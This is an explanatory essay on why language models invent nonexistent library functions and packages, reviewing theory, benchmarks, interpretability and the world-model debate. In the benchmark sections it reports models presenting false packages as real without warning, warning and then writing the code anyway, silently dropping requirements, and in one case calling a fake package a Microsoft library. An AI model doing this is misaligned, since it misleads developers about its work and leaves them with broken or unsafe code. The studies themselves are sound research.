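In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship by controlling how often facts were repeated in the training data. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 facts about films. As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to 50%. The bound allows a rate this far below the singleton share because miscalibration rose too. Small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, also hallucinated more when trained on made-up biographies with more singletons.

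The same experiments support the role of calibration. When Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the biographies ten times late in one small model's training, the model became more miscalibrated and its hallucinations fell by about 40%. But in two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition cut them by 8% to 10%. Miscalibration alone is evidently not enough to reduce hallucinations, and it also matters which outputs the model becomes more confident in.

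### Are function names like birthdays?

The singleton rate must be close to zero for the functions of a popular library. `read_csv` appears in countless programs, and even the less common file-reading functions appear in many tutorials. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a pretrained model to hallucinate about facts it has seen repeatedly. Yet models have often invented references to books and articles, even though real titles also tend to appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that such errors come from the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The same may well be true of function names.

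The Is-It-Valid theorem doesn't explain `read_yaml` either. In the earlier example of a library with ten functions and 1,000 plausible names that it lacks, a model could spread 70% of its probability over the ten real functions and put the other 30% on one tempting false name. As a classifier, it would misjudge only that name, which accounts for 0.05% of the test, and δ would be zero. The theorem's minimum error rate would then be slightly negative, which is consistent with the model's actual error rate of 30% but uninformative. The theorem is most informative when errors are spread thinly over many names, and a convention tends to concentrate them on a few.

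The theory fits better if one counts questions rather than names, which is how a singleton is defined. Pandas and YAML are both common, but programs that load YAML into a pandas table are much less common. A popular library can therefore have many rare questions, and most questions about an obscure library are rare. This is consistent with Spracklen and colleagues' finding that models invented names more often for newly popular Python questions and packages.

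#### Where conventions help

Even for a rare question, a function name is usually less arbitrary than a birthday. The pandas function `drop_duplicates` could just as well have been called `remove_duplicates`, so a model has to learn the right name from examples. But only a few names are plausible. If a question has only four wrong answers, the term 2/min|E_c| is 0.5, and a singleton rate of 0.20 no longer implies any errors. A model that guessed evenly among the five names would be right a fifth of the time, compared with once in 365 for a birthday.

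Often the naming convention nearly determines the name. Kalai and Vempala contrast arbitrary facts with systematic ones, such as 572 < 120,523, which a model can work out from a rule even if it has never seen them. They see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about systematic facts. If pandas had a reader for every file format, called `read_` plus the name of the format, the readers' names would be systematic facts, and `read_yaml` would be correct.

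#### Where the convention has a gap

Real conventions fall in between. Roughly two thirds of pandas' functions for reading a format have a matching function for writing it, such as `to_json` for `read_json` and `to_parquet` for `read_parquet`. But `read_sas` and `read_spss`, which load files from two statistics programs, have no matching functions for writing. Pandas can also produce a table for the typesetting system LaTeX with `to_latex`, but it has no `read_latex`.

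The original theory does not account for such cases, because it assumes that all the statements a model has not seen are, on average, equally likely to be true. By that assumption, `pd.read_yaml` would be as likely to exist as `pd.read_umbrella`. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption by dividing statements into those the model has seen, those that patterns in the data make plausible but do not settle, and a vast remainder that is almost certainly false. A plausible statement has a probability of being true between α and β. The expected ratio of true to false statements among the model's plausible guesses must then lie between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β).

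That work is about scientific discovery, but the same arithmetic applies to names. If a model had never seen a pandas function for writing data and derived one from each function for reading data, about two thirds of its guesses would be right. It could improve that share only by learning more about pandas or by keeping to its safest guesses, which would make it miss some real functions.

Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then checked the proposals against results published after the models' training data ended. Models trained on data with more singletons made more correct discoveries. The statistic that predicts hallucinations therefore also predicted correct guesses, as one would expect if both come from the probability that a model assigns to things it hasn't seen.

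Pandas itself recently added `read_iceberg`, which reads tables in the Iceberg format. A model trained on older text could have produced that name by the same steps that lead to `read_yaml`. The guess `read_iceberg` now works because the pandas developers added that function, but `read_yaml` still fails because they haven't added it.

### Why different models invent the same names

Churilov tested five models and found 104 nonexistent package names that all five produced. Models from different companies would rarely agree on such names if they invented them at random. One of the two causes he suggests is the informal package names in tutorials, which several models can learn because companies collect much the same public web pages.

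The other is a convention that models extend too far. On npm, an organisation can publish packages under its own prefix, or scope, so `@ember/service` looks like a package from the makers of Ember, a framework for building websites. Programs do import `@ember/service`, but it is a module inside Ember's main package and nobody can install it separately. Models that have learned how scoped names usually work put it in install commands anyway. This mistake is harmless because only the Ember organisation can publish under that scope.

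Neither cause depends on a particular company's methods, and the overlap between models is consistent with that. For each pair of models, Churilov divided the number of names that both invented by the number that at least one invented. The average was 0.22. The highest figure, 0.34, was for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which come from different companies. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one of the lowest, at 0.18. Churilov can't tell whether the high overlap comes from shared data or similar naming habits.

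*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* appears to offer stronger evidence of a shared cause, but some of that evidence may result from how the study identifies package names. It reports that 45% of the invented packages, known as crates in Rust, were real modules that models had mistaken for packages. More than half of the distinct names of this type came from more than one model, compared with a quarter of the other invented names. The study treats the first part of any path in the code as a package name. Ordinary Rust programs import a standard module once and then refer to it by its short name, so some of these "inventions" may be correct code, which would also explain why so many models share them. Several of the most frequent names are standard Rust types with a stray letter in front, probably because the study extracted them from the text incorrectly. Many of the other frequent names exist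 in other languages or operating systems. This finding is more useful because it suggests that models take names from one setting and use them in another.

Language models invent functions in the same way. Instant, a database service, used one operation, `tx.update`, both to add records and to change them. Many other libraries have a separate operation for adding records, and language models kept writing `tx.create`. Niki says in *Gaslight-driven development* that the models were suggesting what every developer would think of first. Instant has since added `tx.create` to its API.

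## Can a model tell that an interface does not exist?

A model can sometimes tell that an interface does not exist. Models usually reject or correct a misspelled package name, and several can identify most of their own inventions when asked about each name directly. But when a request presents a plausible false name as real, even large models usually write code for it. Researchers have also found signals inside models that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones, although the clearest evidence concerns athletes and films rather than software.

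### A test made of impossible requests

When a task is solvable, a failed test doesn't show whether the code has an ordinary bug or relies on something the model invented. Dasu and colleagues therefore wrote 270 requests that each contain something false or impossible. Of these, 118 are for things that are theoretically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in a stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory. A second group contains plausible names for things that do not exist, such as a package, module or compiler setting. The remaining requests include misspelled package names, where a good answer corrects the spelling, and altered textbook problems, where a good answer solves the altered version.

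Another 91 requests served as controls. Each was an impossible request edited slightly to make it solvable, for instance by replacing the false package with a real one that does the same job. A model that refused everything would do well on the 270 requests but fail all the controls.

The researchers gave all 361 requests to 17 open models, ranging in size from 6.7 to 671 billion parameters, and collected one answer per request from each, or 6,137 in total. Claude Opus 4.6 was given a note explaining what was wrong with each request and labelled each answer as a hallucination, a refusal or correct. Answers that warned that a package might not exist but used it anyway counted as hallucinations.

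To check the judge, one of the researchers labelled 138 answers by hand. The judge agreed with 94% of these labels, and Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.91. The true agreement may be somewhat lower, because the researchers re-examined every disagreement before settling the human labels. Most of the remaining disagreements involved controls in which a model had used a real package but invented one of its methods.

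The models hallucinated on 54% of the 270 requests and refused 31%. They gave sound answers to the other 15%, often by correcting a name. Only one of the 1,547 answers to the controls was a wrongful refusal, so the models had plenty of room to refuse more.

### Larger models know more theorems than names

The hallucination rate ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B. Larger models generally hallucinated less, but the improvement was much greater for theoretical impossibilities than for false names.

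| Model size (billions of parameters) | Models | Theoretical impossibilities, % | Plausible false names, % | npm and Rust packages only, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 | 4 | 84 | 88 | 100 |
| 14 to 32 | 8 | 49 | 71 | 90 |
| 80 and above | 5 | 32 | 61 | 85 |

DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the test, wrote code for all 22 nonexistent npm and Rust packages. Two of OpenAI's open models allow a cleaner comparison by size, because they come from the same family and differ mainly in that respect. Gpt-oss 120B hallucinated on 26% of the theoretical impossibilities and gpt-oss 20B on 30%. On plausible false names, the rates were 80% for the 120B model and 79% for the 20B model.

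The groups differ in more than size. The four smallest models date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers ran every model up to 32 billion parameters in compressed form. For false names, the correlation between size and hallucination is also just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059).

Still, the pattern fits the gaps in training text described earlier. Textbooks state that certain algorithms are impossible, and a model that has learned the theorem can apply it to new requests. But almost no text states that a particular package was never published, and there is no general rule from which a model could infer it.

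### What makes a false name convincing

The models hallucinated on 14% of requests with a misspelled package name, compared with 94% of those with a well-formed but false npm name. A misspelling is close to a real name that appears often in training text, so the model can correct it, but a well-formed false name looks like thousands of real ones and has no obvious correction.

The rates also differed between languages:

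| What the request planted | All 17 models, % | Five largest models, % |
|---|---|---|
| npm package (JavaScript) | 94 | 87 |
| Rust crate | 87 | 84 |
| C header file | 76 | 68 |
| Go module | 63 | 50 |
| PyPI module (Python) | 63 | 50 |
| Java API | 33 | 15 |

Models do worst in JavaScript here, whereas Churilov found higher rates in Python for all five of his models. The two studies measure different abilities. Churilov's prompts did not supply false names, so his rates depend on how well a model remembers or constructs the right name. Dasu and colleagues supplied the false name, so their rates depend on whether the model rejects it. A model could be good at recalling popular npm packages and still be unable to tell whether an unfamiliar one exists.

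The size of the registries may explain why npm names are so hard to reject. Churilov counts about 4.2 million registered names on npm and 857,000 on PyPI. A model can remember only a fraction of npm's packages, so not recognising a name is weak evidence that the package doesn't exist. Java's standard library, by contrast, is a limited set of extensively documented classes, so a nonexistent method is easier to notice. Neither study tested this explanation, and the differences between languages are based on few requests, only twelve of them for npm.

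The hallucination rate also varied with the wording of the request, which had one of ten framings. It was 64% when the user wanted an example for internal documentation, 63% when the user described modernising a service, 44% for a casual question and 43% when the user claimed to be learning the language. Rates for requests that mentioned a deadline or instructions from a "tech lead" fell in between, so pressure doesn't seem to be the main factor. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models comply more when the work sounds already approved. But each request appeared in only one framing, so some of the difference may come from the requests themselves. The 95% interval for the gap between the documentation framing and the casual and learner questions is 8 to 34 percentage points.

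The outcome depended more on the request than on the model. Differences between requests explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between models explained 15%. Eleven requests fooled all 17 models, and ten fooled none.

### Warnings that models give and then ignore

In 66% of the hallucinations, the model gave a complete answer with no warning. In another 19%, it said the item might not exist or the task might be impossible, and then wrote the code anyway. These hedged answers made up 4% of the hallucinations from the two oldest models but 29% of those from the three models that hallucinated least. Dasu and colleagues infer that models learn to notice a problem before they learn to act on it. That is plausible, but the judge and the human labeller agreed on the type of hallucination in only 67% of cases, so the percentages are approximate.

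In 13% of the hallucinations, the model solved a different task or dropped a requirement without saying so. Some answers to requests with planted names were ordinary, working code with the false name added in a comment or an explanation. Checking the imports against a registry would find nothing wrong with these.

#### The exception

Only MiniMax-M3 did much better than the rest on plausible false names, hallucinating on 31% of them and on 50% of the npm and Rust packages. It reasons at length before it answers, which may give it more chances to detect a false name. But reasoning alone doesn't explain the result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B also reasons, yet it hallucinated on 68% of the 270 requests, compared with 37% for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which doesn't reason.

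MiniMax-M3 reasoned at such length that on 28 of the 361 requests it used up its limit of 16,384 tokens without giving an answer. Eight of these requests were solvable controls. With a limit eight times as high, it finished 23 of the 28. The study counts the empty answers as hallucinations, which adds about five percentage points to the model's hallucination rate.

MiniMax-M3 could be convincing when it did fail. When it was asked to use a nonexistent npm package for cleaning HTML submitted by users, it described the package as a lightweight library from Microsoft. A developer who trusts Microsoft would have less reason to look the name up.

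#### Closed models

The 17 models included no closed frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and Dasu and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to those models. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested closed models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 950 conversation starters, 200 of which were coding questions. They counted installations, imports and function calls that refer to nothing real, such as `pandas.read_jsonl`, which is similar to `read_yaml`. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it.

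Those figures are averages that also cover law, medicine and research questions. The coding questions require the model to come up with names itself, for example by listing five libraries that perform a certain task, so the results don't show how often a closed model would accept a false name from a user. Closed models could well do better than the open ones at rejecting false names, given how much the rate varied even among the open models.

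### Asking a model about its own inventions

The simplest way to find out whether a model has any relevant knowledge is to ask it directly. Spracklen and colleagues took real and invented package names from the output of four models and asked each model, "Is [package name] a valid Python package?" GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek were right more than 75% of the time about names from their own output. GPT-4 Turbo did best, with precision and recall both at 0.89. CodeLlama called most names valid, so it missed many of the names it had invented.

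These models had produced names that they could later identify as invented. One likely reason is that a model that has written `pip install` has to continue with some name, even if its best candidate is an invented one. A yes-or-no question lets it reject the name without having to find a better one.

A check with 89% accuracy can still produce mostly false alarms, because most names are real. Suppose a model invents 36 of every 1,000 package names, about GPT-4 Turbo's rate in that study, and correctly classifies 89% of both real and invented names. It would flag about 32 of the 36 invented names but also about 106 of the 964 real ones, so fewer than a quarter of the flagged names would be invented.

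Spracklen and colleagues also tried to use this ability to correct the output. Two models judged the names they had just produced and tried again, up to five times, if they judged any name invalid. The share of invented names fell from 16.1% to 13.0% for DeepSeek 6.7B, but only from 26.3% to 25.5% for CodeLlama 7B. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* reports a larger effect for Python across eight models, from 24.7% to 19.0%. In the same study, always picking the most likely token gave 19.3%, so self-correction had no clear advantage over changing one setting.

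### Token probabilities

If a model is unsure which name is right, its uncertainty may show in the probabilities it gives to the next token. The usual measure is entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

The sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary, and p(v) is the probability of token v. Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and 1 bit when two tokens each have probability 1/2. It rises further as the probability spreads over more tokens.

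*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) points out a problem with the common practice of averaging entropy over a whole answer. A single wrong token, such as a misspelled function name, can break a program but hardly affects the average. For example, if 199 tokens have an entropy of 0.1 bits and one has 2 bits, the average is only 0.11 bits. The paper proposes scoring a program by its most uncertain token or tokens instead. Using only the highest value, the score in this example would be 2 bits.

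High entropy tends to accompany mistakes. *AdaDec* (2025) fed correct programs to nine small open models, token by token, and recorded where each model ranked the correct next token. The correct token tended to rank lower when entropy was higher, so the paper proposed a system that pauses at uncertain tokens and reconsiders them. Other systems use low confidence to decide when to look up documentation.

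Uncertainty is only a partial sign that a model is inventing a name. A model may be unsure whether to call a variable `df` or `data` when either would work. It may also be confident in a name that doesn't exist because the name follows a convention. When Spracklen and colleagues tried three settings that discard unlikely tokens, the rate of invented packages rose slightly, which suggests that many invented names are among the model's most likely choices.

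Entropy should be even less useful when the user has supplied the package name. The model only has to copy the name from the request, so each token will be highly predictable whether or not the package exists.

### Features for known and unknown names

A model computes token probabilities in the last step of processing text. Before that, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which it updates layer by layer. Researchers search these numbers for features, which are patterns that often correspond to a concept a person can name.

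In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced such features in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name was unfamiliar to the model, and it replied that it could find no record of him. They found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever the model is answering as an assistant. When they asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball".

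When the researchers then strengthened the "known" features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they weakened those features during the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave uncertain replies.

The same mechanism can fail. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the "known" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name, although it did not have the answer. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline to answer. A model could invent a function in a similar way. Pandas and YAML are both familiar, so a request that combines them may activate these features even if the training data contained no function that connects them. Lindsey and colleagues did not test this on code.

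They also report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their changes to the features had to be large compared with normal activity, and strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline to answer the question about Jordan. The circuit they describe is probably only part of the mechanism.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had earlier found similar features in small open models from Google and Meta (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Across all four types, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown names. One of the "unknown" features responded to the misspelled "Michael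 Joordan", but also to well-formed names such as Wilson Brown, an invented player.

Strengthening this feature in Gemma 2 2B made the model decline nearly every question, and removing the feature's direction made it decline far fewer. The researchers had identified the features in the version that had only been pretrained, yet the features affected refusals in the chat version. Post-training therefore seems to connect refusals to a distinction the model has already learned, which matters for attempts to train models to abstain.

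The features are less reliable for telling whether an answer is correct. In a related Gemma model, the best "uncertainty" feature separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a name that it did not know, it leaned towards "yes".

### Probes that look for invented code

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states to predict a label, such as whether a name is invented. It can detect patterns that the model's answer doesn't reveal, and it adds little computation because the model produces the hidden states anyway.

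The best evidence comes from ordinary prose rather than code. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag made-up names, dates and citations while a model was writing. In long answers, simple probes far outperformed methods based on the model's uncertainty, and the approach worked in models with up to 70 billion parameters. Package names are entities too, so similar probes might flag invented ones.

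In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) studied models that call tools. This is closer to writing code, because a tool call has a name and parameters, much like a function call. Their probes detected wrong tools and badly formed parameters with up to 86.4% accuracy. But an agent usually has a list of its tools in its input, so the probes may be detecting a mismatch with that list. That is easier than detecting that a function is missing from a library the model remembers only from training.

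Several papers apply the idea to generated programs. *CoHalLo* (2025) uses a probe to rank the lines of a program by how likely they are to contain a hallucination. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), a thesis, compares three types of classifier for the same purpose, and *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (2025) uses hidden states to predict whether code is correct. *CoHalLo* cites average hallucination rates of 20% to 60%, which suggests a definition that includes many ordinary bugs. A probe that finds bugs may work by detecting difficult tasks, so its success wouldn't show that the model represents which functions exist.

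A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information. A forum post, *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, makes this point about linear probes. The experiments on Claude and Gemma are stronger evidence of use, because changing the features changed the answers.

### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

Sometimes a model seems to have the knowledge to avoid a failure but does not act on it. The clearest cases are hedged answers, in which the model states the problem but still writes the code. The packages that GPT-4 Turbo first produced and then correctly rejected are another example. Many inventions in popular libraries probably belong in this group too. A model that has seen the list of pandas readers many times could probably recite it without `read_yaml`, yet still write `read_yaml` when a request mentions a YAML file. For such cases, Dasu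 and colleagues suggest asking whether a request is feasible before asking for the code, or withholding code when the model has expressed doubt.

Well-formed false package names seem more like a result of missing knowledge. Larger models do little better on them, and models seldom express doubt about them. In the study, models gave a warning for about 13% of the hallucinations in which the code used something nonexistent, and for about 25% of those in which only the claims were false. Most of the latter concerned theoretical impossibilities.

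A model that gives no warning may still be able to recognize that a package doesn't exist. A better test would be to ask each model, in a separate conversation, whether the packages it had just used in its code exist. If it usually answered no, the problem would lie in how it responds to requests. Spracklen and colleagues ran this test on names that models had invented, but Dasu and colleagues did not run it on planted names.

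Even a perfect "unknown name" feature would not show whether a package exists, because millions of real packages are also unfamiliar to the model. But a model that doesn't recognise a package has no basis for describing its functions and settings. The right response would be to say that it doesn't know the package and ask for the documentation, whether or not the package exists.

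## Is the cause the lack of a world model?

The lack of a world model only partly explains why language models invent functions. Neural networks trained only on sequences build internal models of what the sequences describe, though these are often patchy. But even an excellent model of how software libraries work would not include the fact that nobody has added `read_yaml` to pandas. To avoid inventing the function, a system needs either that fact or some way to tell that it is guessing.

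### The argument from form and meaning

A world model is a system's internal representation of how a domain is structured, which the system can use to work out what is true or what would happen in that domain. The idea is much older than language models. Quanta Magazine recounts that the psychologist Kenneth Craik considered the "power to parallel or model external events" fundamental to both brains and calculating machines. In the late 1960s, a program called SHRDLU answered questions about a handcrafted world of toy blocks, but nobody managed to extend such models to realistic settings.

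In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that language pairs forms with meanings, and that text supplies only the forms. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues concluded that a language model's output is not based on any intention to communicate, any picture of what the reader is thinking or any "model of the world". They described a language model as a stochastic parrot, which stitches together forms from its training data according to how they usually combine, "without any reference to meaning". If they are right, a model can produce both `pd.read_json`, which exists, and `pd.read_yaml`, which does not, because both are well-formed strings and it has nothing that connects either one to the contents of pandas.

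In *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus applies the argument to hallucination. He defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" representations of a set of entities, such as a database of people and their addresses. A language model has no such record of each person, so it has to reconstruct facts from fragments, and he thinks this is why it hallucinates. His closest parallel to invented functions is a summer reading list in the *Chicago Sun-Times* that credited real authors with books they never wrote. He argues that a system would not have this problem if it had a model of which authors wrote which books, which could easily be obtained from the Library of Congress. He also describes a chess game in which ChatGPT moved a queen over a knight, although it could explain correctly that the rules forbid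 this.

Yann LeCun, who left Meta to co-found the company AMI Labs, uses the term differently. In remarks published by Brown University (2026), he described a world model as something that predicts the state of the world after an action, which a system can use for planning. He expects such models to come from video, audio and sensor data, and sees language models as essentially a dead end. AMI Labs develops the alternative, so he has a commercial interest in the question. Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, an interview by one of the company's investors, reports LeCun's view that systems trained to predict discrete tokens don't understand the world. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), however, he accepts that language models can write code and calls them useless for "real signals" such as video, so his main complaint isn't about code.

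Applied to invented functions, the argument has two premises:

1. Learning to predict text teaches a system how people form statements, but does not give it a model of what the statements are about.
2. Without such a model, a system cannot tell a real function from a well-formed name.

It follows that a language model cannot tell real functions from invented ones, so it will sometimes present an invented function as real. People who offer this diagnosis usually also assume that a system with a world model would not invent functions. The premises don't imply that, because a world model could be necessary to avoid inventing functions without being enough.

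### Models that learned more than form

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tested the first premise with Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip the opposing discs they trap. They trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares a player can choose. They didn't tell the model that the tokens stood for squares, or that the game had a board and rules. Training on 20 million randomly generated games reduced the share of illegal moves among the model's top predictions from 93.29% to 0.01%. This result can't have come from memorizing games, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

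The researchers then looked for a representation of the board inside the model. A probe on the model's hidden states could tell whether a square was empty, black or white with an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers altered the hidden states so that the probe's output changed for one square. The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the predictions had stayed the same. Altering the hidden states worked even for boards that no legal game can produce.

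*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that the model records each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player whose turn it is, and that simple vector arithmetic can edit this record. Marcus calls the Othello work the only solid result of its kind he has seen, but still describes the world model as "alleged".

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) describes an experiment closer to code. It used Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid. The training data contained 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands. Five pairs of grids preceded each program, showing the world before and after the program ran but never in between. The trained model, with 350 million parameters, wrote correct programs for 92.4% of 10,000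 new tasks. As the model wrote, a probe could recover the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle after each command, with a combined accuracy of 82.3%.

A probe that powerful might compute the robot's position from a simple list of commands. To check, Jin and Rinard kept the hidden states but gave the commands new meanings, so that `turnRight`, for example, moved the robot forward. They then trained new probes to predict the robot's position under the new meanings. If the hidden states held only a list of commands, the new probes should have been as accurate as the old ones. Instead, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 76.1% for the most powerful type of probe and from 79.1% to 66.7% for a simpler one. The model therefore represented some of what the commands do, but the modest drop suggests that the probes computed part of the answer from the commands.

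Bender and Koller conceded that a system could learn meaning from programs paired with tests, but only if its developers equipped it to interpret the tests. Jin and Rinard did not build this ability into their model, so their result counts against this condition. Their result doesn't show that a model can learn what a library contains, because the Karel programs in the experiment used only five commands, none of which was ever missing.

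The two experiments refute the first premise as a general claim. A weaker version could still be true, because a model may learn something about the world but still get much of it wrong.

### A map with streets that do not exist

A high rate of legal moves is weak evidence of a good world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. In more than 99% of positions, every column is still open, so a program that chose columns at random without looking at the board would almost always make a legal move.

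The researchers therefore tested whether a model treats two sequences alike if they lead to the same state. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest routes, one from routes that were shortest under slightly altered distances, and one from random walks. They also tested the models by forcing them to take random detours.

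| Training routes | Legal next turns, % | Same place treated alike, % | Valid routes without detours, % | Valid routes with a 10% chance of a detour at each turn, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 10 | 99 | 8 |
| Shortest, altered distances | 100 | 5 | 96 | 3 |
| Random walks | 100 | 50 | 99 | 100 |

The map that the researchers reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* describes many nonexistent streets connecting distant intersections. Random mistakes don't explain these features, because when the researchers added mistakes to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

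An invented street resembles an invented function because both connect real things in a way that nobody built. The differences between the three models also suggest why code is hard to learn from. A random walker eventually takes every street, so a street missing from the data probably doesn't exist. Drivers taking the shortest route leave many real streets unused, so a street's absence from their data is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Similarly, an Othello model trained on random games did well on the new tests, while one trained on championship games did badly. Public code is more like the championship games, because programmers call the functions they need and rarely explore the rest of a library.

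The same paper tested large language models on small logic puzzles about seating arrangements. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were possible. This result is now mainly of historical interest because the newest models tested date from 2024.

### Good predictions without the law behind them

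A model can also predict almost perfectly without finding the principle that generates its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a star. Its predictions of the planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and used software to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The search produced a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended on a mass but not on distance. When they gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law of gravitation.

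Vafa and colleagues trained models to reconstruct the board in Othello. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but the wrong boards frequently had the same legal moves as the real ones. The models had kept "enough of" the board to determine which moves could come next.

For invented functions, this finding weakens the world-model explanation. To avoid inventing `read_yaml`, a model needs to know only what can come next, which here means the names that can follow `pd.`. It could have that knowledge and still completely misunderstand tables, files and memory. So the shallowness that these experiments reveal does not cause the error. Othello models are good at predicting what can come next because the rules and the position determine every legal move, whereas no rule determines the names in pandas.

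All of these networks were small and learned from a single kind of data, so the results show what prediction can and can't produce rather than what a commercial model has learned. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) warns that probes can make a world model look sound when it isn't.

### Can current models predict what code does?

For software, a world model in LeCun's sense would predict what happens when a program runs. *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026), a survey of alternatives to ordinary language models, argues that next-token prediction captures correlations between tokens rather than cause and effect in code. This would explain why models write programs that look right but crash.

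Recent evidence supports this criticism. In *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs*, Bogomolov and Zharov (2026) asked models to predict how real software would behave: whether a test would pass, what type of error would occur, how much memory and time the program would use, and which parts would use the most. All the models, including frontier ones, did only modestly well, and their performance was brittle. The researchers interpret this as a notable lack of understanding of how software runs, as opposed to how people write it. But many good programmers would also struggle with some of these questions, such as predicting a program's peak memory use.

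Training can improve such predictions. *CWM* (2025) presents a language model that learned from records of Python programs running step by step. It predicted programs' outputs about as well by writing out each step in the same format as by reasoning in words, and used an average of 497 tokens instead of 1,164. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), researchers trained models to simulate programs, including ones the models had written, and to use the simulations to choose among candidate solutions. This improved the models' results on competitive programming problems.

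Critics could fairly reply that execution records are the kind of data they said was missing. Many current coding models are also trained with rewards for code that passes tests, so they no longer learn from human-written text alone. But these models still produce code one token at a time, so token prediction itself doesn't seem to be the obstacle.

The argument also cannot rest on a general inability to reason. A contributor to *Hunting undead stochastic parrots*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, recalls that Bender and Koller once claimed no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals". AI systems have now proved major open problems in mathematics.

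A system that can do this may still invent a pandas function. A model that reasons well enough can derive a theorem from axioms, as mathematicians do, but nobody can derive which functions pandas contains, because that depends on what its developers decided to write.

### Knowing how a library works and knowing what it contains

Knowledge about a library includes both regularities and contingent facts. In pandas, the names of functions that load files start with `read_`, most of these functions take a file path, and calling a missing function raises an `AttributeError`. These are regularities. Contingent facts could have been different without breaking any rule. For example, pandas has `read_json` but not `read_yaml`.

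Suppose two versions of pandas were identical except that one had `read_yaml`. Both would follow the same conventions, so a system that knew only the conventions would have to answer a request about a YAML file the same way for both. It would either invent the function in one version or overlook it in the other. More reasoning wouldn't help, because the conventions don't indicate which version the user has. This happened in practice when pandas added `read_iceberg` without changing any convention.

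A person who knows pandas well but has never loaded a YAML file could also guess `read_yaml`. Someone who knew nothing about the library would be much less likely to come up with that name, so the guess is better evidence of a good mental model of pandas than of a missing one.

*MLE-World* (2026) treats these two kinds of knowledge separately. It describes a world model for code that predicts the output of machine-learning programs without running them. Besides the program, the model receives a list of the installed packages and their versions, an overview of the data and the time limit. Even a good simulator of Python needs the package list, because it can't work out which packages are installed on a particular computer.

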